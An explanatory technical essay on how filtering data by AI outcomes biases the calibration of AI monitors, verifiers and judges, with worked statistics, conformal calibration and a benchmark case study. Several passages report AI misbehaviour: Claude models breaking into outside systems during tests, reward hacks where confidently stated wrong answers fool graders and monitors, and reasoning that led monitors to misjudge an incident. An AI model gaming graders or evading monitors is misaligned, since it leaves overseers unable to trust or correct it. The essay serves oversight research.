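# Selection effects when AI-filtered data is used to calibrate or train AI overseers

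## How filtered data reaches the systems that check AI

Companies that build AI systems cannot read everything those systems produce, so they leave most of the checking to other programs, many of which are also AI models. A monitor scores outputs or whole transcripts for bad behaviour and flags those above a threshold. A verifier scores an answer, or the reasoning behind it, for correctness. A judge is a language model instructed to grade another model's work, and a reward model produces the numerical score that a model is trained to increase. Here, "overseer" means any system that judges an AI's outputs.

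Some AI overseers learn from labelled examples, and almost all need a calibration set, which is a collection of labelled cases that the developer uses to set the threshold or adjust the scores. Very often this data has already passed through a filter, a rule that decides which records or labels enter a dataset. In AI development, the outcome tends to depend on what an AI did, such as whether its answer was correct, whether a judge approved it, or whether a monitor reacted to it. Cases like the excluded ones still come up when the overseer is in use, so a monitor can catch 95% of the bad transcripts in its calibration set and far fewer in deployment. The developer cannot detect this difference from the calibration set alone.

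### Where the filters sit

The most familiar filter keeps correct answers. In rejection sampling, a model generates several answers to one question and the developer keeps only those that pass a check. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) describes the usual method for mathematics, which is to keep the attempts whose final answer is right and train a model on them. When a model trains on its own filtered answers, the procedure is a form of self-training.

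Developers have a good reason to filter their data. *daVinci-Agency* (2026), a paper on training data for long tasks, reports that the language model GLM-4.6 averaged 0.421 over five benchmarks after fine-tuning on filtered data and 0.205 after the same fine-tuning without the filter. Few developers who see those results will stop filtering, so the practical problem is how to work with filtered data.

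When checking the final answer is not enough, another model does part of the checking. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), which describes a vision-language model for physical tasks, samples four reasoning attempts per question and uses a language-model critic to reject those that are incoherent, repetitive or poorly grounded in the image. *STAR-S* (2026), which teaches models to reason about safety rules, uses a moderation model to keep a sample only if the model being trained refused a harmful request or complied with a harmless one. The model trained on those samples then generates the data for the next round.

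Some systems set their own problems. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* that this only shifts curation to whatever determines if an attempt is admissible, such as a known answer, a Python interpreter, or a majority vote among the model's own attempts.

Monitors filter data too. In its April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that it uses the same tools to monitor episodes of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and to filter data for supervised fine-tuning. Flags also influence what people examine. After Claude models had broken into outside systems during security tests, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan picked out. Claude did not review the other 98%. A dataset later built from the reviewed transcripts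 would lack any relevant transcripts that the initial scan missed.

### One answer's route to a calibration set

*Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026) reports counts for one such pipeline. In its recommendation task, the model reorders a list of items and should rank the one the user actually chose first. A frozen copy of the model writes eight responses to each of 6,000 prompts. A verifier checks each set of eight in order and keeps the first response that finishes its reasoning, returns a valid list different from the original, and ranks the chosen item first. If none of the eight qualifies, the prompt contributes nothing. For the smaller of two models, the verifier kept 1,940 of the 48,000 responses, one each for 32.33% of the prompts.

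Most of the loss comes from dropping whole prompts. The filtered data excludes the 4,060 prompts on which the model never passed, which are the hard ones for this model. For each remaining prompt, the verifier keeps only the first successful response, so the data also excludes the failures before it and any later responses, right or wrong.

In that experiment, the responses that passed the check were used to train the model that produced them. If a developer then calibrates a verifier for the same task on the stored accepted responses, which are clean and readily available, the calibration set will contain no responses that failed the check and no prompts of the kind the model fails on. Once deployed, the verifier will have to catch failed responses, many of them to exactly those kinds of prompts.

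Calibration can also drop cases. *MiRD* (2026) presents a method for answering open-ended questions with a statistical guarantee. It cites several earlier methods that discard a calibration question when none of the model's sampled answers is acceptable. MiRD keeps every question by scoring the known true answer instead. In *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers*, Vellore and Jha (2026) compare each new text with pools that contain only correctly classified training examples. They do not filter the calibration set by correctness, which they say would invalidate their method's statistical guarantee.

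Even a well-intentioned developer may have no unfiltered source of labels. *ConformalGuard* (2026), a method for limiting false alarms when a classifier's score triggers an action, relies on examples of legitimate events that were cleared automatically, reviewed by an analyst or confirmed by a customer. The paper acknowledges that each of these routes introduces its own selection bias.

### What the overseer learns and what it needs

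The target population is the full set of cases on which the overseer will work. The kept data are the records that passed the filter. For each case, let X stand for what is on record about it (the prompt, the output, perhaps a score). Let Y be the true label, 1 if the output really is good and 0 if it is bad. Let R, the keep indicator, be 1 if the filter kept the case and 0 if it did not. The developer wants P(Y | X), the chance that an output with these features is good. The kept data supply P(Y | X, R = 1), the same chance among survivors. Bayes' rule connects the two:

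P(Y = 1 | X, R = 1) = P(Y = 1 | X) × P(R = 1 | X, Y = 1) / P(R = 1 | X)

The two probabilities are equal when the last ratio is 1, that is, when, among cases with the same X, good outputs survive filtering at the same rate as all outputs.

In a hypothetical case, a model answers 1,000 questions of one type and gets 600 right. A check passes 95% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones, so it keeps 570 right answers and 40 wrong ones, and 93% of the kept answers are right. An overseer that learned from them would estimate a 93% chance of correctness for a type of answer that is right 60% of the time. With a perfect check, that estimate would be 100% for every question type, and the overseer would have no wrong answers to learn from.

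### Three ways for data to go missing

Statisticians studied this problem long before language models existed. In *Inference and Missing Data*, Donald Rubin (1976) asked when an analyst can ignore the process that made some of the data go missing. The standard vocabulary of three missing-data mechanisms developed from his answer. In the setting that matters most here, X is recorded for every case, only Y can be missing, and cases are independent. The three mechanisms then differ in what the probability of keeping Y depends on.

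- **Missing completely at random:** P(R = 1 | X, Y) is the same number for every case. *Example:* a company draws 1% of all transcripts by lot and has people label them.
- **Missing at random:** P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1 | X), so that among cases with the same recorded features the true label makes no difference. *Example:* people label half of the transcripts with a high monitor score and 1% of those with a low score, drawn by lot within each group, and the scores stay on file.
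- **Missing not at random:** P(R = 1 | X, Y) still varies with Y among cases with the same X. *Example:* a developer keeps an answer only if it is correct.

The name of the middle category, "missing at random", can mislead, because the data can be missing in a very lopsided way as long as recorded information accounts for the lopsidedness. The same filter can therefore fall into a different category if records are lost. If the company in the second example deletes the monitor scores, its labels are no longer missing at random, because the scores are related to the true labels and nobody can condition on them any more. People also can't tell which mechanism produced the labelled cases from those cases alone, so they need to know how the filter worked.

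Rubin's own definition is more general. Let φ be the unknown parameter that governs the missingness. The missing data are missing at random if, for every value of φ, the probability of the pattern of gaps that occurred, given the observed and missing values, is the same whatever the missing values are. In *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?*, Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) call this "realised" missing at random, because it concerns only the pattern of gaps and the observed values that the analyst has. Most later authors meant a stronger condition, "everywhere" missing at random, which covers every pattern and every dataset that could have arisen.

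The statisticians Heitjan and Diggle disagreed in print over an example in which a measurement could go missing depending on its own value but never did. Heitjan called the data missing at random and Diggle denied it. Both were correct by their own definitions, but Diggle's was stricter because it also considered what could have gone missing. The stricter definition is the relevant one for an overseer in daily use, because recall and false-positive rates are claims about future batches.

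Rubin's conditions for ignoring the mechanism depend on the kind of inference. For likelihood-based or Bayesian inference about θ, the parameter of the data, the analyst may ignore it if the data are missing at random and φ is "distinct" from θ. The two are distinct if any value of one can occur with any value of the other and, in the Bayesian case, they are also independent in the prior. For inferences about how an estimate behaves over repeated samples, Rubin required that the data be both missing at random and "observed at random". Seaman and colleagues note that these two requirements together amount to the realised form of "missing completely at random", a phrase Rubin did not use. They also show that the usual maximum-likelihood estimates and intervals can be used if the data are everywhere missing at random, the parameters are distinct, and the standard errors come from the observed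 information (the curvature of the likelihood in the actual data). *Missing Data Assumptions* (2021) likewise argues for weakening Rubin's conditions in that setting.

A raw average can still be biased when data are missing at random. Suppose that 200 transcripts are truly bad, and that the monitor flagged 100 of them with a high score and gave the other 100 a low score. Its recall, the share of truly bad outputs that it flags, is 50%. Under the labelling scheme in the second example above, people will label about 50 of the flagged bad transcripts and one of the unflagged ones. Recall computed on the labelled set is 50 out of 51, or 98%. Weighting can correct this error because the scores are on file, but only if someone applies it.

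### Missing labels and missing records

The previous passage assumed that X survives for the cases without a label. Often it does, and only the label is missing. The transcript is stored, but nobody has established whether it is good or bad. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a study of heart-attack prediction, traces this problem through two literatures. Machine-learning researchers use the term selective labels, after work by Lakkaraju and colleagues in 2017, for cases where an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. The closely related problem in medicine is verification bias, which Begg and Greenes analysed in 1983. Doctors send only some patients for the definitive test, so the measured accuracy of the preliminary test is wrong.

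Time and money can fix missing labels. An internal setting at Anthropic once switched off both the blocking and the logging of bioweapons flags on contractors' chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company had no list of flagged chats, but it still had the transcripts, so it ran a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, over every human turn from the period and got 1,197 high-risk transcripts to examine. Anthropic also recovered missing data in its search for break-ins. An earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts had overlooked a set with internet access, which the company found only while assembling files for METR, an outside evaluator. One of those transcripts contained a fourth incident, which was seven months old by then.

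A missing record is worse. If the pipeline deleted the rejected outputs, there is no X for them, so nobody can relabel them or compute how likely each kind of case was to survive, which weighting requires. The only remaining option is to produce the data again. This is feasible in the recommendation pipeline, because whoever holds the 6,000 prompts and the frozen model can sample new responses from the same distribution and keep them all. But if an agent acted on live systems whose users and files have since changed, no rerun will recover the lost episode.

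Filtering can also remove steps from within a record. Li and colleagues warn that cleaned-up transcripts of successful agents often omit failed actions, retries and recoveries. Even if every episode is included, a monitor calibrated on such transcripts gets no examples of an agent making a mistake and correcting it.

*SarcasmReasoner* (2026), a method for training models to recognise sarcasm in text and images, trained its answering model only on attempts with correct conclusions, but trained its judge on complete attempts with both right and wrong conclusions. The judge's data was still filtered, because two existing judge models scored each attempt and a score was kept only where both agreed. The new judge therefore got no supervision on the scores where those two models disagreed.

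### Correct according to which checker

A pipeline has no direct access to the truth, which Y has stood for so far. "Correct" in a dataset's description usually means that the output passed a particular checker. In the recommendation pipeline, a response with the right item on top still fails if its reasoning is unfinished, so the check measures completeness as well as accuracy. Li and colleagues treat correctness as relative to a verifier for this reason, and they list errors in both directions. Rule-based checkers reject right answers in an unexpected form, while superficial cues can sway model judges. They want every claim of correctness to come with the checker's version, the filtering rule and the known failure modes. Even an accurate check of the final answer doesn't verify the reasoning, since a model can reach the right conclusion on grounds that the evidence does not support.

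In the made-up example, the checker let 40 wrong answers through. All 610 surviving answers are recorded as correct, so the recorded share of correct answers is 100%, while the true share is 93% among the survivors and 60% in the population. The checker causes two separate faults, selection and mislabelling.

An AI filter's mistakes can depend on how the model under examination behaves, so they may not be random. When Anthropic tested a key part of its training monitor on realistic reward hacks (ways of scoring well without doing the task), the monitor detected about 90% of them. The hacks it did not reliably detect included one in which the model states a wrong answer so confidently that a grader model accepts it. Such an answer can pass both the grader and the monitor and enter the kept data as a success. Anthropic found the same weakness when it ran new monitors, which read a model's reasoning,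 on the break-in transcripts. They missed the worst incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the model's environment as simulated.

Human reviewers can also mislabel the data. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that reviewers sometimes dismissed monitors' flags on faulty training environments as false positives, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. A dataset built from those decisions would have recorded the monitors' correct flags as errors.

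## Identify what the filter depends on

Filtering often leaves some measurements valid. A developer can identify them without collecting new data by listing every variable that affected the decision to keep a case, then comparing that list with the variables each measurement conditions on.

Let V stand for everything on the list. If nothing outside V affected the decision, the keep probabilities in the previous section's formula cancel out, and for any other fact A about a case

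P(A | V, R = 1) = P(A | V)

Any proportion among cases that share a value of V is therefore the same in the kept data as in the target population, as long as the filter kept some of those cases. This condition is called overlap.

Four measurements matter most for an overseer. Recall and the false-positive rate (the share of truly good outputs that the overseer flags) are proportions among cases with the same true label, so a filter that used only the true label can't change them. Precision, the share of flagged outputs that are truly bad, is a proportion among flagged cases, so a filter that used only the flag can't change it. A calibrated score equals the actual frequency of the event it predicts among cases given that score, so it stays calibrated after a filter that used only the score.

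### Writing the list

A dataset's description rarely names every variable the filter depends on. The recommendation pipeline in the previous section seems to select on correctness, but it also stops at the first response that passes. If all eight responses to an easy prompt pass, the verifier keeps one of eight right answers, or 12.5%. On a hard prompt, where each response has an independent one-in-eight chance of passing, the model produces an average of one right answer and the verifier keeps an average of 0.66. A right answer to the hard prompt is about five times as likely to be kept, so prompt difficulty belongs on the list of variables.

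A filter can depend on variables that appear nowhere in its code. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* gives the example of a weighing scale that fails more often as it wears out. If the heavier objects come later, the recorded weights are distorted, and the analyst may never notice the cause. Updating a checker halfway through data collection creates the same problem. The list should therefore include the checker's version and the variables that any earlier filter depended on. It also matters whether anyone recorded each variable for the rejected cases.

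### Three filters on the same transcripts

Suppose a company has 1,000 transcripts, of which 100 are bad. Its monitor flags 70 of the bad ones and 90 of the good ones. The table shows what each of three filters would leave and what the company would compute from what remains.

| Filter | Bad, flagged | Bad, missed | Good, flagged | Good, unflagged | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
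| None | 70 | 30 | 90 | 810 | 70% | 10% | 44% |
| Keep all bad, half the good | 70 | 30 | 45 | 405 | 70% | 10% | 61% |
| Keep all flagged, a tenth of the unflagged | 70 | 3 | 90 | 81 | 96% | 53% | 44% |
| Keep what an approver passes | 5 | 25 | 45 | 810 | 17% | 5% | 10% |

**The true label.** Keeping all the bad transcripts and half the good ones, drawn by lot, uses nothing except the true label. Let π1 be the chance that the filter keeps a good output and π0 the chance that it keeps a bad one. Among outputs with score s, the odds of a good output in the kept data are

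P(Y = 1 | s, R = 1) / P(Y = 0 | s, R = 1) = (π1 / π0) × P(Y = 1 | s) / P(Y = 0 | s)

so the log-odds shift by log(π1/π0) at every score. Here the shift is log(1/2), or −0.69. The odds that a flagged transcript is good fall from 90:70 to 45:70, which raises precision to 61%. The imperfect check in the previous section shifts the log-odds up by log(0.95/0.10), or 2.25, which is how 60% became 93%.

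Machine-learning researchers call this label shift or prior probability shift. The overseer's false-positive rate and recall stay the same because the distribution of features within each class does not change, as *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) explains. A developer who knows both keep rates can recover the original scores by subtracting the shift from the log-odds. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that this kind of adjustment doesn't change the size of an error in the log-odds, although it may increase or decrease the error in the probability. An error of 0.5 in the log-odds turns 50% into 62%, but 95% into only 97%.

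If the filter removes every bad output, π0 is zero and no adjustment is possible. A developer can still measure the false-positive rate on the remaining good outputs and set a threshold that limits false alarms, but can't measure recall without bad outputs. A monitor that flags 10% of good outputs might catch every bad one or none.

If a filter depends only on the overseer's score, as when it keeps all flagged transcripts and a tenth of the unflagged ones, then good and bad outputs with the same score are equally likely to be kept. So P(Y | s, R = 1) = P(Y | s) at every score where data remain. In the example, 44% of flagged transcripts and 3.6% of unflagged ones are bad, both before and after filtering. But recall in the filtered data rises to 96%, because the filter discards 27 of the monitor's 30 misses.

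The measured precision is still correct here because the filter treats all flagged transcripts alike. Suppose instead that 80 of the 160 flagged transcripts have very high scores and contain 55 of the 70 bad ones. If reviewers label only those 80, they'll measure a precision of 69% instead of 44%. The fraction of bad transcripts at each score is still right, but the labeled sample includes only very high scores.

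If a filter depends only on recorded features of the case, such as the type of task, P(Y | X) does not change for the types that remain. Recall, the false-positive rate and precision within each type also stay the same. The overall figures can change because they depend on the mix of types. If a monitor catches 90% of bad coding transcripts and 50% of bad browsing transcripts, and the two are equally common, its overall recall is 70%. After a filter drops all browsing transcripts, measured recall is 90%.

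A score's calibration can fail in the same way, because a score contains less information than the full record. Suppose a monitor gives a score of 0.8 to equal numbers of coding and browsing transcripts, and 90% of the coding transcripts and 70% of the browsing transcripts are bad. The score is correct overall but too low for data that contains only coding transcripts. This kind of change is usually called covariate shift, and *Shift Happens* (2021) warns that it can hurt any classifier that falls short of the theoretical best.

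**An approver with its own information.** In the last row of the table, another AI model reads each transcript and decides whether to keep it. This approver responds to many of the same cues as the monitor. It rejects 65 of the 70 bad transcripts that the monitor caught and passes 25 of the 30 that the monitor missed. It also passes all 810 unflagged good transcripts and half of the 90 flagged ones. The monitor's measured recall falls to 17% because 25 of the 30 surviving bad transcripts are ones that both models missed.

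A different approver could make the measured recall too high instead. If it rejected 25 of the 30 missed transcripts and only 5 of the 70 caught ones, 65 caught and 5 missed would remain, and the measured recall would be 93%. Without knowing what the approver noticed, a developer can't tell which direction the error goes. The log-odds shift also varies with the score. The original approver multiplies the odds of a good output by 7 among flagged transcripts and by 1.2 among unflagged ones, so a single correction can't fix both groups. To address this, a developer can label some of the rejected transcripts, test how much the results change under different assumptions, or model the unrecorded cause explicitly.

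Mistaking one type of filter for another can lead to large errors. Under label shift, a developer can estimate how common bad outputs are from the share of unfiltered traffic that the monitor flags:

share bad = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

The monitor in the example flags 16% of all transcripts. With the recall and false-positive rate from the data that kept all the bad transcripts and half the good ones, the formula gives 10%, which is correct. With the rates from the score-filtered data, it gives −85%, which is impossible and would alert the developer. With the rates from the approved data, it gives 94%, which is wrong, though nothing in the arithmetic shows it. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) describes how to update a classifier's probabilities using the ratio of such an estimate to the old class share.

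The next table gives the general result for each filter. It assumes that the overseer and its threshold stay fixed.

| The keep decision depends on | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a draw by lot) | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| True label, both classes present | Survives | Survives | Changes | Log-odds of "good" shift by log(π1/π0) |
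| True label, all bad outputs deleted | Unknown | Survives | Always reads 0% | Lost |
| Overseer's score | Changes | Changes | Survives if all flagged cases have the same keep rate | Survives where data remain |
| Recorded inputs | Survives within each type of input | Survives within each type | Survives within each type | Survives within each type |
| Approver with unrecorded information | Changes | Changes | Changes | Changes |

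"Changes" means that the filter can alter the measure, though it may happen not to. Conformal guarantees, which are meant to bound an overseer's error rate, need a similar check because they also assume that the calibration cases resemble the new ones.

### A formatting rule that hid a bias

A filter can look like routine cleaning and still depend on the overseer's own behaviour. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) studied verifiers on multiple-choice questions about long videos. The model Qwen3.5-27B wrote eight reasoned answers to each question, and a verifier looked at a sample of the video's frames and picked one. The weakest cross-family verifier, Phi-3.5-Vision, picked option A too often on several benchmarks. The paper measures this with "A-lift", the rate at which the verifier picks A minus the rate at which A is correct. On MLVU-Test, A-lift over all responses was 8.6 points.

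The verifier, Phi-3.5-Vision, was supposed to reply in the form "Answer: X", but in many cases it returned only a letter. A bare letter is a complete answer, yet a rule that keeps only responses with the "Answer:" marker discards it. The researchers compared the two formats in eight runs across three benchmarks and several frame counts. Among bare letters, A-lift was between 6.7 and 32.4 points and statistically significant in every run. Among marked answers, it was not significant in any run, though one came very close (p = 0.0501). The formatting rule removed 22% to 63% of the responses, and the bias was no longer visible in the rest.

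The rule also made the verifier look more accurate. On MLVU-Test with 24 frames, 71.5% of the marked answers were correct, compared with 54.8% of the bare letters and 64.9% of all responses.

The rate at which the verifier picked A differed between removed and kept responses in all eight runs, with p below 10⁻¹³ in the six runs on MLVU-Test and Video-Holmes. This could have happened if A was correct more often on the questions behind the removed responses. The researchers checked with Fisher's exact test, which compares proportions in two groups, and found no significant difference in how often A was correct (p between 0.30 and 0.74 in the eight runs).

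Harder questions could be another explanation. The researchers measured difficulty without the verifier by checking how often a majority vote among Qwen's eight answers was right. On Video-Holmes and EgoSchema, this accuracy did not differ significantly between the questions behind the removed responses and the others. On MLVU-Test with 24 frames, the vote was right on 66.5% of the questions behind the removed responses and 77.0% of the others. That gap was not significant after a correction for multiple tests, and it shrank to 5.1 points among questions of the same task type.

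The best evidence comes from questions that received a bare letter at one frame count and a marked answer at another, because the question and its correct answer stay the same. A was chosen 25 points more often in bare letters than in marked answers on 81 such MLVU-Test questions, and 18 points more often on 340 from Video-Holmes. Only four of those questions showed the opposite shift. The frame count explains little of this, since its effect was at most 2.4 points on questions where the format never changed.

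InternVL3-38B, a stronger verifier that always used the marker, served as a control. On the 197 MLVU-Test questions where Phi-3.5-Vision gave bare letters at 24 frames, InternVL3-38B had an A-lift of 1.0 point, compared with 27.9 for Phi-3.5-Vision. So those questions don't make every verifier favour A. But because InternVL3-38B never gave bare letters, this control can't show whether it would also have favoured A in that format.

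For this dataset, the list of filter variables has to include the response format, which the verifier determined. If the raw responses were saved, anyone can restore the bare letters and measure the bias again. But for some earlier runs, the researchers stored only the extracted letter and the correct answer, so they could not recheck the extraction.

*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) applied a stricter rule in a study of models' stated confidence. It kept only responses with both a readable answer and a readable confidence figure, which left 574 of 1,368. The paper warns that models may produce unreadable responses more often when they are unsure, which would inflate measured overconfidence. Long reasoning may also produce readable responses more often, in which case the comparisons between short and long reasoning cover different questions. The paper treats both as risks and limits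 its claims to the readable responses.

### A benchmark built from model failures

Filters of this kind also shape public benchmarks. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) screened the expert-written questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* against leading models. An exact-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question passed only if at most one model answered it correctly. About 13,000 of 70,000 submissions passed and went on to human review. The researchers acknowledge that the resulting low scores are "partially by design".

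The rule also affects measured confidence. The benchmark reports calibration error, which summarises the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. On its *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard page, Scale Labs notes that the first models had errors above 80% and accuracy below 10%, and calls this strong evidence of hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) objects that the metric doesn't measure hallucination, since a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence would have no calibration error. The collection rule is a separate reason to doubt that these results are strong evidence of hallucination.

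A perfectly calibrated model can appear overconfident on a benchmark it helped to screen. If its confidence is spread evenly from 0% to 100%, it gets half of the submitted questions right, and its mean confidence on the other half is 33%. If the benchmark keeps exactly the questions it got wrong and reuses the same answers, its accuracy is zero. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) defines overconfidence as mean confidence minus accuracy, so the model's overconfidence goes from zero across all submissions to 33 points on the benchmark.

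When the model answers the questions again, the result depends on why it failed. If it repeats the same mistakes, the 33 points remain. If each attempt is an independent draw, answers given with 80% confidence will still be right 80% of the time, and the filter only makes the set of questions harder. Real models probably fall between these extremes.

The filter can also distort results for a model that took no part in the screening, if that model tends to fail on the same questions as the screening models. Suppose the new model is right on 80% of the questions where it states 80% confidence, and the screening models all fail on 10% of the questions it gets right and 70% of those it gets wrong. The filter then multiplies the new model's odds of being right by 1/7, so its accuracy on the surviving questions is about 36%. The distortion should be largest for the screening models themselves.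 *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found signs of such an effect in earlier datasets of questions written to defeat a particular model.

We can't tell from the published scores how much of the measured overconfidence comes from the filter. Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* that OpenAI's o1 model had a mean confidence of 93% and an accuracy of 8% on the benchmark. Suppose a screening model had stated 93% confidence on all 70,000 submissions. It must have failed on nearly all of the 13,000 that passed the filter, so it was right on at most about 81% of the total. It would then be overconfident by at least 12 points on the full pool, and perhaps by far more. Under those assumptions, the filter could account for most of an 85-point gap, but not all of it.

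Han and colleagues also tested the models on GSM8k, a set of simple mathematics problems, where o1 had 100% confidence and 96% accuracy. OpenAI's o3 was overconfident on Humanity's Last Exam, with 55% confidence and 20% accuracy, but underconfident on GSM8k, with 84% confidence and 97% accuracy. If a developer used Humanity's Last Exam to recalibrate o1's confidence, the adjusted scores would mark its most confident answers as almost certainly wrong, including those on GSM8k.

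GSM8k is much easier, so this comparison can't separate the effect of selection from the effect of difficulty. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* found that overconfidence rose with difficulty on a test with four difficulty levels, so hard questions may produce some of the gap even without screening.

Psychologists had a similar dispute about people. In the early 1990s, some argued that quiz-takers seemed overconfident partly because researchers had chosen unrepresentative questions. Critics replied that representative questions were just easier. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, reviewed studies with two-option questions and found a difference in overconfidence between selected and representative sets that difficulty could not explain. They also found that the link between difficulty and overconfidence almost disappeared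 once they controlled for two statistical artefacts. One is that errors at either end of a confidence scale can only go in one direction. The other is that researchers calculate overconfidence by subtracting accuracy from confidence, so accuracy that is low by chance looks like high overconfidence. A rule that keeps questions because models failed them will pick up many questions on which accuracy was low by chance.

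The filter will also keep questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. If 5% of the 70,000 submissions had wrong keys and no model's answer matched any of those keys, those 3,500 questions would make up 27% of the 13,000 that passed the filter. Human reviewers then have to find them. Phan and colleagues put the rate of expert disagreement on the benchmark at 15.4%.

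*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked all 2,500 questions in the finished benchmark, accepting 668 unchanged, revising 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain. On the questions whose problem or answer was revised, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52% and its calibration error fell from 63 to 28. Much of its apparent overconfidence on those questions therefore came from faults in the benchmark. However, the corrections may favour the models and so exaggerate the improvement, because the reviewers used models' answers as evidence when deciding which questions to accept. They would have been less suspicious of a wrong answer key that the models matched than of one the models contradicted.

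Scores on the original benchmark have since improved. In late November 2026, the top model on Scale Labs' leaderboard had an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39, and the next had 46.5% and 20. Newer models may share fewer failures with the models that screened the questions, which would weaken the selection effect, but they may also judge their own answers better. Lower stated confidence would also reduce calibration error. Han and colleagues found that o3's calibration error of 34 was about the same as the 36 it would have had with random confidence figures. In September 2026, the Center for AI Safety replaced some easy questions with harder ones in HLE-Rolling, an updated version of the benchmark. If current models' results determine which questions count as easy, the update introduces the same selection effect for newer models.

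## Set a threshold with a guarantee

Most overseers produce a score, and a developer has to decide which scores lead to action. A threshold adjusted until the error rate looks right on labelled data may do worse on new cases. Conformal calibration picks the threshold with a counting rule that limits the error rate for any scoring model and any distribution of data. It assumes only that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution doesn't depend on their order. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable, but calibration cases that went through a filter usually aren't exchangeable with new cases that didn't.

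### Score, rank and quantile

Suppose an overseer gives every output a probability of being good and a probability of being bad. The developer lets it answer "good", "bad" or "both", where "both" sends the output to a person, and wants the answer to include the true label at least 90% of the time. Split conformal calibration, which uses labelled data split off from the training data, takes four steps:

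1. For each of n calibration cases, compute a nonconformity score V, which is high when the true label is surprising. A common choice is V = 1 − p(true label).
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest, and compute k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the permitted error rate.
3. Use the k-th lowest score as the threshold q.
4. For a new output, return every label y for which 1 − p(y) ≤ q. If no label qualifies, the answer is empty and counts as a miss.

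With 99 calibration cases and α = 10%, k is 90, so q is the 90th lowest score.

The proof is short. Let V* be the new case's score, computed with its true label, which nobody knows yet. The answer includes the true label exactly when V* ≤ q. If no two scores are equal, that happens exactly when V* is among the k lowest of all n + 1 scores. Exchangeability makes V* equally likely to hold any of the n + 1 ranks, so

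P(V* ≤ q) = k / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α

Rounding k up adds at most 1/(n + 1) to the coverage, and ties can only raise it. Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, stresses that the argument does not depend on the system's quality. A poor overseer still reaches 90% coverage, but it has to answer "both" more often.

The number of calibration cases limits the coverage a developer can guarantee. If α is below 1/(n + 1), then k is larger than n and no finite threshold provides the guarantee. The 90% coverage is also an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. Mouzouni calculates that with 50 calibration cases, there is about an 11% chance of drawing a set whose threshold gives less than 85% coverage.

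### Calibrating on correct cases only

Now suppose the overseer gives the true label the higher probability in 80% of cases, and the developer calibrates only on those cases. Every score in the calibration set is then below 0.5, and so is q. When the overseer is wrong about a new case, the true label has a probability below 0.5 and a score above 0.5, so the answer never includes it. When the overseer is right, the answer includes the true label 90% of the time. The actual coverage is therefore 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, or 72%.

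A test on more of the same filtered data would still show 90% coverage. The filter also prevents the overseer from expressing doubt. With q below 0.5, a label needs a probability above 0.5 to qualify, so the overseer can never answer "both". On unfiltered data, 90% coverage requires a threshold high enough to include half of the cases the overseer gets wrong. That puts q above 0.5, so the overseer answers "both" whenever its higher probability is at most q.

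This is why Vellore and Jha leave their calibration set unfiltered. Filtering their training examples doesn't invalidate the guarantee, because those examples only help define the score, and the proof allows any score fixed before calibration.

*TECP* (2025), a method for open-ended questions, does apply the filter. It samples several answers to each question and drops the question if none of them is close enough to the known answer. It then splits the remaining questions at random into calibration and test sets, which are exchangeable, so the test should confirm the promised coverage. But nobody can apply this filter in deployment, because it requires the true answer. If none of the model's sampled answers is acceptable for 20% of questions, a 90% guarantee on the remaining questions again becomes about 72% across all questions.

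If a developer keeps those questions, such guarantees are meaningful only above a minimum error rate, because no set of sampled answers can contain an answer that the model never produced (*Beyond Surface Statistics*, 2026). To handle this, Mouzouni ranks the sampled answers by frequency and adds "none of the sampled candidates" to the end of the list. If ten samples give B seven times and C three times, the list is B, C, "none". Calibration determines how far down the list the returned set must go. With probability at least 1 − α, the set then contains an acceptable answer or "none", which indicates that the model may not have produced one.

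The warning can be crude. If the threshold is two places and all ten samples agree on B, the set is B and "none", so every unanimous question gets a warning. This is inconvenient, but it shows the developer that the model fails on many questions, a problem that dropping those questions from calibration would have hidden.

### False alarms and "confirmed-legitimate" cases

Many monitors need a limit on false alarms instead. For this, the developer calibrates on good cases only and turns each new suspicion score into a conformal p-value:

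p = (1 + number of calibration cases that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

The monitor flags the case if p ≤ α. By the same ranking argument, it flags a good case with probability at most α, provided the calibration cases are exchangeable with the good cases it will be run on.

*ConformalGuard* applies this to phishing and spam, using 2,000 legitimate emails for calibration and a target false-positive rate of 1%. For Claude Sonnet 4, a threshold tuned on validation data produced a false-positive rate of 4.0%, and the conformal threshold produced 0.8%. Recall fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. GPT-4o's recall fell much more, from 88.7% to 56.4%, because it gave only ten distinct scores and the only threshold that met the target was far too strict. Averaging three runs gave finer scores and raised recall to 73.2%. The guarantee covers the false-positive rate but not recall.

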